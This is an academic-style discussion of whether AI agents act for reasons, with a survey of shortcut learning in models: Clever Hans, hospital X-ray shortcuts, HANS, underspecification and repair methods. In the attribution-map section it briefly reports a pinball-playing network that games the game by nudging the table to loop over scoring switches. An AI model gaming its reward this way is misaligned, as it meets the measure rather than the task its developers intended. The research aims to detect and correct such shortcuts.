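The table compares a simple loan classifier, Dargasz's robot and an agent built on a current language model against the main conditions for acting for a reason. The agent is a language model inside software that gives it memory and tools and lets it plan.

| Condition | Loan classifier | Bridge robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does what a real reason favours | Often | Usually, within its few rules | Often, over a very wide range of tasks |
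| Has some contact with the fact | A number in a form | A proposition, such as that someone is in the water | Text, images and the results of its own searches |
| Acts because of that contact | Yes, if changing the fact changes the output | Yes, by design | Often, though it is hard to tell which facts counted |
| Responds to what makes the fact a reason | No sign of it | No | Disputed |
| Has a stable disposition to respond | Only for cases like those in its training | Yes, wherever the same facts recur | A question for experiments |
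| Takes the fact to favour the act | Only in the loose functional sense | It has a rule that says so | It can say so, but whether it means it is disputed |

The classifier acts for reasons only if thermostats do. Its decisions have a basis, which may be a good one, but it doesn't distinguish a fact that is a reason to lend from one that merely correlates with repayment.

The robot does better, since anyone can look up the rule that made it turn back for a swimmer. But if we ask why a person's being in the water counts in favour of a rescue, the only answer is that the judge said so, because only the judge understands why it does. Beside a safe swimming pool, the robot would interrupt its delivery to drag out bathers who were in no danger, because its rule mentions water and not danger. A judge could correct this only if the robot had some way of representing danger. Mantel's Anna, who gives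 Bill a birthday present only so that he will lend her money, is in a similar position, though the robot isn't selfish. Both respond to a fact that is a reason, but not to what makes it one.

Children also learn from corrections, and a small child may share her toys only because her father told her to. But she usually comes to see the point of sharing, and may one day tell her father that he is being unfair. The robot can receive new rules but cannot criticise the ones it has.

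Language-model agents are the difficult case. When asked why it stopped to warn a user about a drug, such an agent can explain the dose, the danger and why the danger matters, and can keep answering further questions. It therefore seems to meet Graff's demand for answers to further why-questions, provided the answers are accurate. But a model trained on a large amount of human writing could also give good answers that had nothing to do with why it acted, and only experiments can distinguish these from accurate ones.

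Semler finished her thesis, which concludes that language models lack mental states, in January 2025, and agents have become much more capable since. Their progress weakens any argument that relies on what these systems can't do, but it doesn't refute her, because being able to do longer tasks isn't the same as having beliefs. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, who considered the newer agents, still doubt that a language model with today's surrounding software has the capacities Rawls described. One reason is that a person exercises a sense of justice over a whole life, while a running copy of a model may last only a few minutes.

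Persistence may matter for being a person, but it seems less important for acting for a reason. The landlord who tore up an eviction notice acted for a reason even if the change in him lasted only one morning. For a single decision, the test that exposes Anna is more useful. The test is to keep the fact, remove whatever makes it a reason, and see whether the agent still does the same thing. If the agent warns a user about a dangerous dose but gives the same warning to a novelist whose character takes that dose, the danger to the user probably wasn't its reason for the warning.

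## Right answers on the wrong basis: Clever Hans and shortcut learning

An agent may give right answers on a basis unrelated to what makes them right, and often the only way to find out is to change the circumstances and see whether the answers change too. In 1904 Oskar Pfungst, a psychologist in Berlin, tested a horse called Hans this way.

Hans's owner, a retired mathematics teacher named von Osten, had taught him to answer questions by tapping his forefoot. Hans seemed able to add, read, spell, recognise musical notes and work out the day of the week for a given date. Thousands of people watched him, including expert horse trainers, and nobody spotted a signal. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made fraud unlikely. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men reported finding no tricks, and no unintentional signals of any familiar kind. Many people took this to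 mean that Hans could think, though the commission had only recommended further investigation.

### How Hans did it

In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) describes asking Hans questions that nobody present could answer. When he showed Hans number cards that no person could see, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial to rule out the explanation that Hans was tired or upset during the ones he failed. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 right when they repeated each sum with the answer known.

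Such controls fail easily. Hans gave the right weekday for 4 of the 14 dates that the questioner hadn't worked out, but his keeper was standing nearby and knew those four answers.

Pfungst then looked for the sense that Hans was using. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in only 2 of the 35 trials in which he certainly couldn't see the questioner, but in 89% of those in which he could. Von Osten had first insisted on smaller blinders, which Hans strained to see around. In 39 of the 108 trials with the smaller blinders, nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and he answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans had seen nothing, which made it look as if Hans could answer without seeing the questioner.

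Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, von Osten jerked his head up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Two observers with stopwatches, one watching the questioner and the other the horse, checked that the jerk came first. Their timings were clear for two other questioners but less clear for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest. Pfungst got better evidence by giving the signal on purpose. If he asked Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until he had counted to 20, Hans tapped 20.

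Carl Stumpf, the psychologist who directed the investigation, thought von Osten was probably not a fraud. Von Osten didn't know that he was moving. Hans therefore usually answered correctly when the questioner knew the answer, but he was right at most one time in ten when the questioner didn't, which is when a horse that could calculate would be most useful.

### Why training produces shortcuts

Researchers use the term "Clever Hans predictor" for a model that gets right answers by relying on a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail in more challenging conditions, such as real use. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases for comparing models, and a decision rule is the relation between inputs and outputs that a model has learned. Of the many rules that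 fit the training cases, only some also fit held-out cases from the same source, and fewer still work on cases from somewhere else. A shortcut works on the held-out cases but not on the cases from elsewhere.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing. It had learned to classify the pictures by the position of the shape. It could instead have learned to use the shape itself, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules fit the training pictures, and nothing in those pictures indicated which rule the developers wanted.

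The developers couldn't have found out which rule the network had learned by testing it on held-out pictures either, because pictures from the same collection contain the same coincidences. That test would only have shown whether the network had memorised its training pictures.

Any feature that predicts the recorded answers lowers the error in training, and Geirhos and colleagues give several reasons why networks often learn the wrong one. The usual training procedure favours simple rules, and the usual measure of error tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Collecting more data from similar sources often doesn't help. Most photographs of cows include grass, so a network can learn to identify cows by the grass, and a larger collection will mostly contain more cows on grass. The network may fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

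Animals use shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues report that rats seemed to find their way round a maze by fine differences of colour, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were actually smelling the paint. Geirhos and colleagues advise never crediting a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately explain its results. This is a sensible place to start, but the search for an explanation shouldn't stop when the obvious shortcuts fail to account for what a model does.

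### Two models and a scanner

Suppose a hospital wants a model to detect a lung disease from X-rays. Of its 1,000 patients, 500 have the disease. Staff use a portable scanner for patients too ill to leave their beds, so 90% of the patients with the disease have a portable X-ray, compared with 10% of those without it. One model uses only signs of the portable scanner, and classifies patients as having the disease if their X-rays show them. It is right about 450 patients in each group, or 900 in all. Another model detects lesions, the damage the disease does to the lung. Lesions can be hard to see, so this model is right about 85% of each group, or 850 patients in all.

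If the two models make their errors independently, both are right for about 765 patients (90% of 850). A doctor who checked those 765 answers one at a time would find nothing wrong with either model. The models disagree on about 220 patients, and the scanner model is right for about 135 of them and the lesion model for about 85.

When the two features disagree at this hospital, the scanner is right more often. A network that used both features to give the most accurate yes-or-no answers possible would therefore give exactly the same answers as the scanner model. It might only be less confident when it detected no lesion.

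Suppose a second hospital uses portable scanners for half of its sick patients and half of its healthy ones. The scanner model is right about only 250 sick patients and 250 healthy ones, while the lesion model does as well as before.

| Patients | Scanner model right | Lesion model right |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 at the first hospital | 900 | 850 |
| The 50 sick patients at the first hospital without a portable X-ray | 0 | 42 or 43 |
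| All 1,000 at the second hospital | 500 | 850 |

At the first hospital, the scanner model misses every sick patient who was well enough to walk to the X-ray department, which can't be seen from its total score. These patients are probably in the early stages of the disease, when a diagnosis might do the most good.

### Horses, pneumonia and COVID-19

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two models on a collection of 9,963 photographs. The models recognised horses about equally well, scoring 80.5 and 81.6 out of 100. The researchers then used a method that marks the parts of a picture that contributed most to an output. The second model, a deep neural network, relied on the horse and its rider, while the first relied mostly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had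 a tag naming their source.

When the researchers cut the tag out of a horse picture, the first model no longer recognised the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the model classified the car as a horse. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

The same model recognised boats largely by the water beneath them, and classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. The neural network did better over all twenty categories, partly because it had already learned from a much larger and more varied collection. But it recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue strips at the edges of the pictures, which the software produced when it made every picture square. The scores would not have made it obvious that the network had the better basis for recognising horses but a poor one for some aeroplanes.

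Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the patients from both places only by which hospital they came from gave an AUC of 0.861.

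A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on held-out patients from the same two hospitals, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. It scored 0.815 on patients in Indiana, which had supplied no training data. A doctor at Mount Sinai needs to tell her own patients apart, and knowing that they are all at Mount Sinai doesn't help her do that. So the score of 0.931 would have misled her even if she planned to use the network only there.

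The strongest evidence that the network used the hospital as a clue comes from a further experiment, in which Zech and colleagues varied how pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. Each group had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on held-out patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When almost all the cases came from Mount Sinai, so that the hospital strongly predicted pneumonia, the first score rose to 0.899 and the second fell to 0.641.

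A separate network identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Technicians place small metal tokens on patients to mark left and right, and these differed between hospitals. Most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital, so cropping out the tokens wouldn't have been enough to hide it.

The study's Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia. The two networks that were each trained at one hospital did about as well in Indiana as at that hospital, and the network trained at both hospitals had the highest Indiana score of the three. A network that relies partly on a shortcut can still be useful, but its score on data like its training data doesn't measure how useful it is.

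During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams announced models that could detect the disease on chest X-rays. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reported on a study of such models by Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee. Developers had little data on the new disease, and in the worst case they took all their X-rays of infected patients from one collection and all those of uninfected patients from another. A model could then get every answer right by recognising which collection an image came from. The team trained networks in the same way as the published studies and tested them on images from other hospitals, where accuracy fell by half. The networks relied on features such as text markers and the patient's position.

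The team also trained networks on images from a single region, which should have contained fewer such clues, but performance again dropped on images from elsewhere. The team audited hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, so the result was not a fluke of one training run. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) also found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones. DeGrave thought doctors had rarely or never used such models to treat patients, because laboratory tests were available and hospitals are wary of liability.

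### Newer models

In the studies of horses, pneumonia and COVID-19, each training picture came with a label, such as "horse" or "pneumonia". Many developers now build specialised models on top of a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that learns from huge amounts of data without such labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) showed that foundation models can also learn shortcuts and pass them on to the models built on them.

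Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 detector on PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. As developers had done early in the pandemic, they combined a small new collection of 535 X-rays with 2,597 older ones from the NIH. The detector's accuracy, averaged over infected and uninfected patients, was 88.6%. It was right about every NIH patient, but the NIH had taken those X-rays between 1992 and 2015, so none of them could show COVID-19. In the new collection, it wrongly flagged 40% of the uninfected patients as infected. They traced the problem to PubMedCLIP, which treated X-rays of infected patients as similar because they had similar text printed on them.

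They found other examples in models of everyday photographs. CLIP, a general model that learns by matching pictures to captions, relied on a logo in the corner to judge that two pictures of garbage trucks were similar. All the foundation models they tested on pictures of fish responded to the people in the pictures and hardly at all to the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. Text and faces are useful for matching pictures to captions. Two of the other models learned by comparing different crops of the same picture, and people tend to be in the middle. If they're right, more pictures wouldn't help much, because the method favours the wrong features.

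The damage in these cases was moderate. CLIP's accuracy on trucks fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when the researchers put the logo on every picture. A factory inspection system did much worse. It looks for faulty products by measuring how far a new picture differs, pixel by pixel, from pictures of sound ones. It responded mostly to the faults, but partly to fine grain in the background. When the researchers shrank the pictures with better software, which smoothed out the grain, the share of faulty products it missed rose from 4% to 26%. An engineer would have had good reason to expect that change to improve the system.

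Kauffmann and colleagues call Clever Hans effects widespread in unsupervised learning. They found one nearly everywhere they looked, but they examined only a handful of models. We can't infer from these studies how often models in general give right answers on the wrong basis, because researchers tend to look where they already suspect a problem.

A similar question arises with chatbots that can interpret images. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave six models multiple-choice questions based on cases from medical journals, first with the images and then without. On one set, GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. On another set, the drop was under 4 points. The written part of the questions may have been enough to answer them, so the researchers selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each had five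 options, so guessing would give 20%. Without the images, GPT-5 and two other models were right about 37% of the time.

Gu and colleagues suggest that the models were relying on which diagnoses are common, on associations between questions and options, or on questions that had appeared in their training data. They then replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, which should make a question easier. GPT-5's score rose from 66% to 91% when it had the images, but without them it fell to 20%, the score expected from guessing. The original options must therefore have contained clues to the answer.

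GPT-4o had the lowest score on the questions without images, 3.4%, because it often refused to answer, which was the most sensible thing to do.

In another experiment, the researchers took 40 questions and swapped the image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83% to 52%. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret. Since 52% is far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, GPT-5 must often have changed its answer to fit the new image. The models do use the images, but a score of 80% on such questions doesn't show how much the images contributed, and patients in a clinic don't come with a list of possible answers.

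*ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven newer systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, on 32 difficult cases from real patients, of a kind that a surgical trainee should be able to handle. Experts graded the answers. The systems passed 21% of the evaluations, and none passed more than a quarter. Six of the seven had the same score on the multiple-choice cases, so most of the differences between them came from the questions they had to answer in their own words. These results are another reason not to take a high exam score as a measure of how a system will do with patients. They don't show that the systems used shortcuts, since a system can fail a hard case simply because it doesn't know enough.

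### When the correlation is real

The tag happened to be on the horse pictures because of how someone put the collection together. Other misleading features continue to correlate with the right answer in new settings.

In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. But *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that another system in the project, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

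The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent people with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

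The project decided that neural networks were too risky to use on patients, because they had presumably learned the same thing about asthma and nobody could tell what else they had learned. Logistic regression had learned it too, but a person could see the weight on asthma and correct it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate but still readable model on the records of 9,847 of the patients. It again gave people with asthma a lower risk, and did the same for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds heart disease to the list. It suggests that the 1990s network had also learned the chest pain and heart disease patterns, and that nobody noticed because the rule-learning system hadn't found them.

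Asthma isn't quite a shortcut, since it had a lot to do with why these patients survived. The model predicted well how many patients would die under the usual care, and an insurer could have used it unchanged. But the doctor needed to know what would happen to this patient if she went home, and the data contained little evidence about that because hospitals had hardly ever sent such patients home. Asthma is a reason to admit someone with pneumonia, but the model would have treated it as a reason not to.

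Zech and colleagues mention a similar danger with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition by putting a tube in the chest, so X-rays that show a collapsed lung often show a tube as well, and tubes are easier to spot. A model that relied on detecting tubes might do well in any hospital that treats collapsed lungs, but in an emergency department it would miss newly arrived patients who don't have a tube yet.

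Hans's case is more like the tube model than the tag on the horse pictures, although researchers named the tag after him. The questioner's head reliably signaled the right answer because the questioner had already worked it out, just as a tube reliably indicates a collapsed lung because a doctor has already found one. Neither signal is useful until someone else has made the judgment.

| What the output depended on | Why it went with the right answer | Accident or real correlation |
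|---|---|---|
| A tag on horse photographs | It happened to be on many of the horse pictures in one collection | Accident |
| Text markers on COVID-19 X-rays | Infected and uninfected patients came from different collections | Accident |
| Fine grain in factory pictures | The software that shrank the pictures left it in | Accident |
| The hospital that took the X-ray | One hospital had far more pneumonia | Real, but no help in telling apart patients at the same hospital |
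| The wording and options of exam questions | Some diagnoses are more common, and models may have met some questions before | Some of each |
| A history of asthma | Hospitals gave these patients intensive care | Real, but acting on it would remove the care |
| A chest tube | A doctor had already made the diagnosis | Real, but useless before the diagnosis |
| The questioner's head movements | The questioner knew the answer | Real, but useless to anyone who doesn't know it |

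New data from elsewhere can expose a model's reliance on an accidental correlation, as Zech's Indiana patients and DeGrave's outside hospitals did. It is much less likely to expose reliance on a real one. Data from more hospitals would probably have confirmed the rule about asthma, since those hospitals would also have treated these patients aggressively. To see what was wrong with the rule, someone had to read it and know how hospitals treat people with asthma who arrive with pneumonia.

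## How to test and correct the basis of a model's decisions

The easiest way to detect an accidental shortcut is to test the model on data from another source, as when the X-ray model that relied on the scanner is tested at the second hospital. A drop in the score doesn't show what the model was relying on, and it could come from something other than a shortcut, such as blurrier images. A steady score doesn't prove that the basis is sound either, as the asthma rule showed.

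A hospital may not need outside data. If its staff sort their sick patients by scanner, they will find that the model misses all 50 whose X-rays came from the fixed machine. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a stratified evaluation. This method works only if somebody suspects that the scanner matters and the group is large enough to give a meaningful score.

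### Changing one feature at a time

A more direct test is to change one feature of each case, hold everything else fixed, and count the decisions that change. Suppose a technician edits the first hospital's 1,000 X-rays so that the portable ones look as if they came from the fixed machine and vice versa, without touching the lungs. The scanner model changes its answer for every patient and now gets only 100 right. The lesion model changes none of its answers and still gets 850 right. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran a small version of this test by pasting the horse tag onto the Ferrari photo.

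*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the test for programs that classify text. Its main task is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and judges whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, a standard training collection, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. A model could have learned to use "never" as a sign of contradiction, but the correlation in the data doesn't show that it did. To find out, one language model proposes suspicious patterns, a program checks that each correlates with an answer, and another language model rewrites sentences to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning. If the classifier then becomes less confident of the associated answer, it was using the pattern.

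Tests with edited sentences confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT, a small language model from 2018, but only six for RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same sentence pairs. They confirmed none for classifiers that judge whether a review is favourable. The results depend on the quality of the edits, because a classifier should change its answer if an edit changes the sentence's meaning.

Changing one feature at a time can also miss the influence of a feature when others are enough to produce the same decision, as when an applicant's income would have been enough whatever her postcode. Suppose an X-ray model gives 3 points for a lesion, 2 for signs of the portable scanner and 4 for a text marker that appears on most sick patients' X-rays. It subtracts the same number of points when a feature is missing, and diagnoses the disease if the total is above zero. A sick patient with all three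 features gets 9 points. Without the scanner signs she gets 5, and without the marker she gets 1, so neither edit changes the diagnosis. Without both she gets −3, and the model classifies her as healthy although the lesion is still clearly visible.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) analyses models that add up features in this way, and measures how far each edit moves the model's total as well as whether the decision changes. In the example, this would expose the scanner and the marker at the same time.

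### Cases that break the shortcut

Researchers can also write new cases in which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, often called contrast sets. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a well-known set for natural language inference that tests whether models rely on three crude rules. The broadest rule is that a sentence implies any sentence that can be built from its words. This rule gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor", which implies "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer for "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge.

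MNLI contained 2,158 pairs that fit the rule and only 261 that went against it, so training did little to steer models away from it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested four models, including BERT, and all of them scored well on MNLI's ordinary test. On HANS they were almost always right when the crude rules were right, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when the rules were wrong. Guessing would have given 50%, so these low scores are strong evidence that the models were following something like the rules. Online workers averaged only 76% on HANS, but they did about equally well on both kinds of case.

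These models are old, and newer ones rely less on word overlap. *JustLogic* (2025), a test of deductive reasoning, had a similar shortcut. Models had to judge whether a paragraph makes a statement true, false or uncertain, and the uncertain statements were the ones that didn't appear in the paragraph. When the researchers re-scored models on questions where this shortcut couldn't help, scores fell a lot for the weaker models and very little for the strongest. GPT-5.5's lead over the older Llama3-70B grew from 24.2 to 34.1 points.

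### Equal scores, different bases

Testing one model doesn't tell us about every other model that developers trained in the same way. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on HANS cases that swap subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the more successful copies as using syntax, and the others as using something like a bag of words, which ignores word order.

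D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out cases. The procedure doesn't distinguish between these models, so chance decides which one the developers get. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary pictures and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones, where accuracy averaged only 19.7%.

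In another experiment, 100 copies of BERT rated how similar two sentences were, and all of them agreed with human ratings about equally well. D'Amour and colleagues then checked whether the models rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some copies but only 0.3 in others.

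This differs from the example of the two X-ray models, in which the model with the shortcut had the higher score. When a training procedure is underspecified, a model with a better basis may be just as accurate, and the developers could find it by training several copies and testing each. Underspecification also means that a test result applies only to the trained model that was tested, so a bank that retrains its loan model every month has to test it every month, even if the training procedure stays the same.

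### Maps of what the model used

To edit a feature or write a contrast set, someone has to suspect the feature first. An attribution map can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, because it scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The method that Lapuschkin and colleagues used on the horse pictures starts with the network's output score and works backwards. It divides each artificial neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions, until the whole score is divided among the pixels.

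One network played a pinball video game better than people do. Maps of the parts of the screen that influenced its decisions highlighted a few high-scoring switches and ignored the flippers. The network had learned to nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine would have stopped the game after a few hard nudges.

Looking through thousands of maps is tedious, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person need only look at a few from each group. The horse pictures fell into four groups. In one, the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding scenery. In the other two it relied on the source tag, which was in a different position in upright and wide pictures. SpRAy also showed that the network recognised aeroplanes by the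 strips at the edges of the pictures, which people had missed when they checked the maps by hand. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended the method to larger collections by plotting each map as a point, so that groups show up as clusters.

SpRAy did much worse in a recent independent test. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, planted shortcuts in several image collections and tried to recover them. SpRAy worked reliably only when the shortcut was very simple, such as a bright background. In pictures of tissue samples, where the shortcut was each hospital's colour tint, it picked out a few pictures with a black bar. In portraits, where the shortcut was gender, it grouped people by background colour. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender had to draw the clusters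 by hand, and they doubted that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have done so.

A map also shows which parts of an image influenced the model's decision, but not which features of those parts mattered. One of Delzer and Bender's tasks was to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles, which depends on their layers of cells, but mature follicles also tend to be bigger. A map that highlights the whole follicle would be consistent with a decision based on either the layers or the size.

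Researchers can check a mapping method by planting a shortcut. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to recordings of happy speech, and the AUC for recognising happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943. The classifier was evidently using the coughs, so a method that fails to highlight them is wrong about this classifier. Partly wrong explanations can be much less useful than correct ones. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) had 200 people predict a model's outputs with the help of explanations. People given explanations that were 70% correct did about 15 percentage points worse than those given fully correct ones, and not meaningfully better than those given explanations that were 55% correct.

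### Training a model to use the right features

If someone knows which features are irrelevant, she can build that knowledge into training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this by changing the loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces. Theirs has three terms:

$$L = \sum_{n,k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

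The first term rewards right answers. For training case *n* and possible answer *k*, *y* is 1 if *k* is the recorded answer and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ* is the probability the model gives to *k*. The term is therefore large when the model gives the recorded answer a low probability.

The second term, for right reasons, penalises the model for relying on irrelevant features. *A* is a mask that a person fills in, with 1 wherever feature *d* is irrelevant to case *n* and 0 everywhere else. The derivative measures how much the model's probabilities (strictly, the sum of their logarithms) would shift if that feature changed slightly. Multiplying by *A* leaves only the sensitivity to irrelevant features, and squaring the result penalises shifts in either direction. The third term penalises large values of θ, the model's adjustable numbers, a standard precaution against memorising. The two λs set how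 much the second and third terms count.

They tried this on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. In the training pictures the shade of the patch depended on the digit, and in the test pictures it was random. After ordinary training, a network scored 55% on the test pictures, while the same kind of network scored 96% on digits without patches. When they masked the patches, the network did as well as it would have without them.

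λ₁ is awkward to set. Developers usually choose such numbers by seeing what scores best on held-out cases, but if those cases contain the same shortcut, a model that uses it would score better. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. The derivative also describes only small changes to a feature, so a model might pass and still react to a large one. A mask can only mark a feature as irrelevant. Ross and colleagues motivate their work with the case of asthma and pneumonia, but masking asthma would make the model ignore it, when doctors need it to count in favour of admission.

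Someone also has to decide what to mask. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020), experts look at a model's explanations during training and correct them. Ross and colleagues have a method for cases where nobody knows what to mask. They train a model, mask whatever it relied on, train another, and repeat until accuracy falls. An expert can then choose the model whose decisions have the best basis. On the digits, the second model ignored the patches, though a later one went back to them in some cases.

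Developers can instead change the training data so that the shortcut stops working. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 HANS-style pairs to MNLI, increasing its size by about 8%, and BERT then did very well on HANS. But when they left some kinds of sentence out of the additions, BERT sometimes relied on crude rules. It got 0% on pairs in which a passive first sentence implies the second, probably because the additions included many pairs in which it doesn't.

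A repair called deep feature reweighting takes less computation because it retrains only the network's last layer, using a balanced set in which the shortcut appears equally often with each answer. Ravuru and Srivastava built balanced sets automatically from the patterns they had confirmed, and this raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 points.

Delzer and Bender compared ways to repair a model when data are scarce. Most of their tests used only 800 training pictures, and for a given answer as few as eight of them went against the shortcut. The table gives accuracy averaged over four groups, one for each answer with and without the shortcut. The penalty method descends from Ross and colleagues' approach. In the last method, a program alters each picture just enough to change the model's decision, and an expert says whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered picture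 goes into the training data with its old label.

| Task and shortcut | Before repair | Last layer retrained on balanced data | Penalty for using the shortcut | Altered pictures checked by an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | 51.1% | 52.1% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's tint, strong correlation | 55.3% | 63.2% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
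| Cancer in tissue; hospital's tint, weaker correlation | 75.4% | 81.8% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of follicles; size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The method with altered pictures came first in six of the nine tests, but the "expert" was a second model trained on data without the shortcut, which a hospital with this problem wouldn't have. The paper assumes that a human expert could do the same job, which is plausible for smiles and less certain for tumours. Retraining the last layer probably did worse than it should have because, with no spare data, it reused pictures the network had already memorised. On the follicles, where the balanced set was larger, it nearly matched the best method.

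Repairing one shortcut can make another one worse. Suppose developers train the point-adding model to ignore the scanner but don't know about the text marker. A patient with a lesion and a portable X-ray but no marker used to get 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 point and a correct diagnosis. Now she gets 3 − 4 = −1, and the model misses her disease. Alavi proves that in models of this kind the accuracy of the worst-off group never falls as repairs cover more shortcuts, but other groups can lose accuracy, as this patient's does.

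Developers who train on edited data also risk including bad edits. In one of Alavi's simulations, a single edit that changed the right answer, among 1,000 training examples, reduced accuracy on the worst-off group to zero. The training data were free of noise, and penalising large weights, as in Ross and colleagues' third term, restored some tolerance of bad edits. With program-generated edits, Alavi's repair method beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did less well than with exact edits. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) also changes the data, removing the shortcut before training. The resulting models came close to one trained on clean data.

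### What passing a test establishes

Suppose that in every test, a hospital's model changes its diagnosis when the technician edits out the lesion, and keeps it when he changes the scanner signs, the marker or the patient's position. The hospital can then expect the model to go on conforming to the reasons for a diagnosis when those particular things change. Alavi shows how to put an upper bound on the error rate across such changes, using a sample of edits that people have checked. The bound doesn't cover combinations of edits, or shortcuts that nobody thought to edit. Collecting more ordinary X-rays wouldn't remove this limit, because two causal accounts can fit the same X-rays but imply different results if a feature changed.

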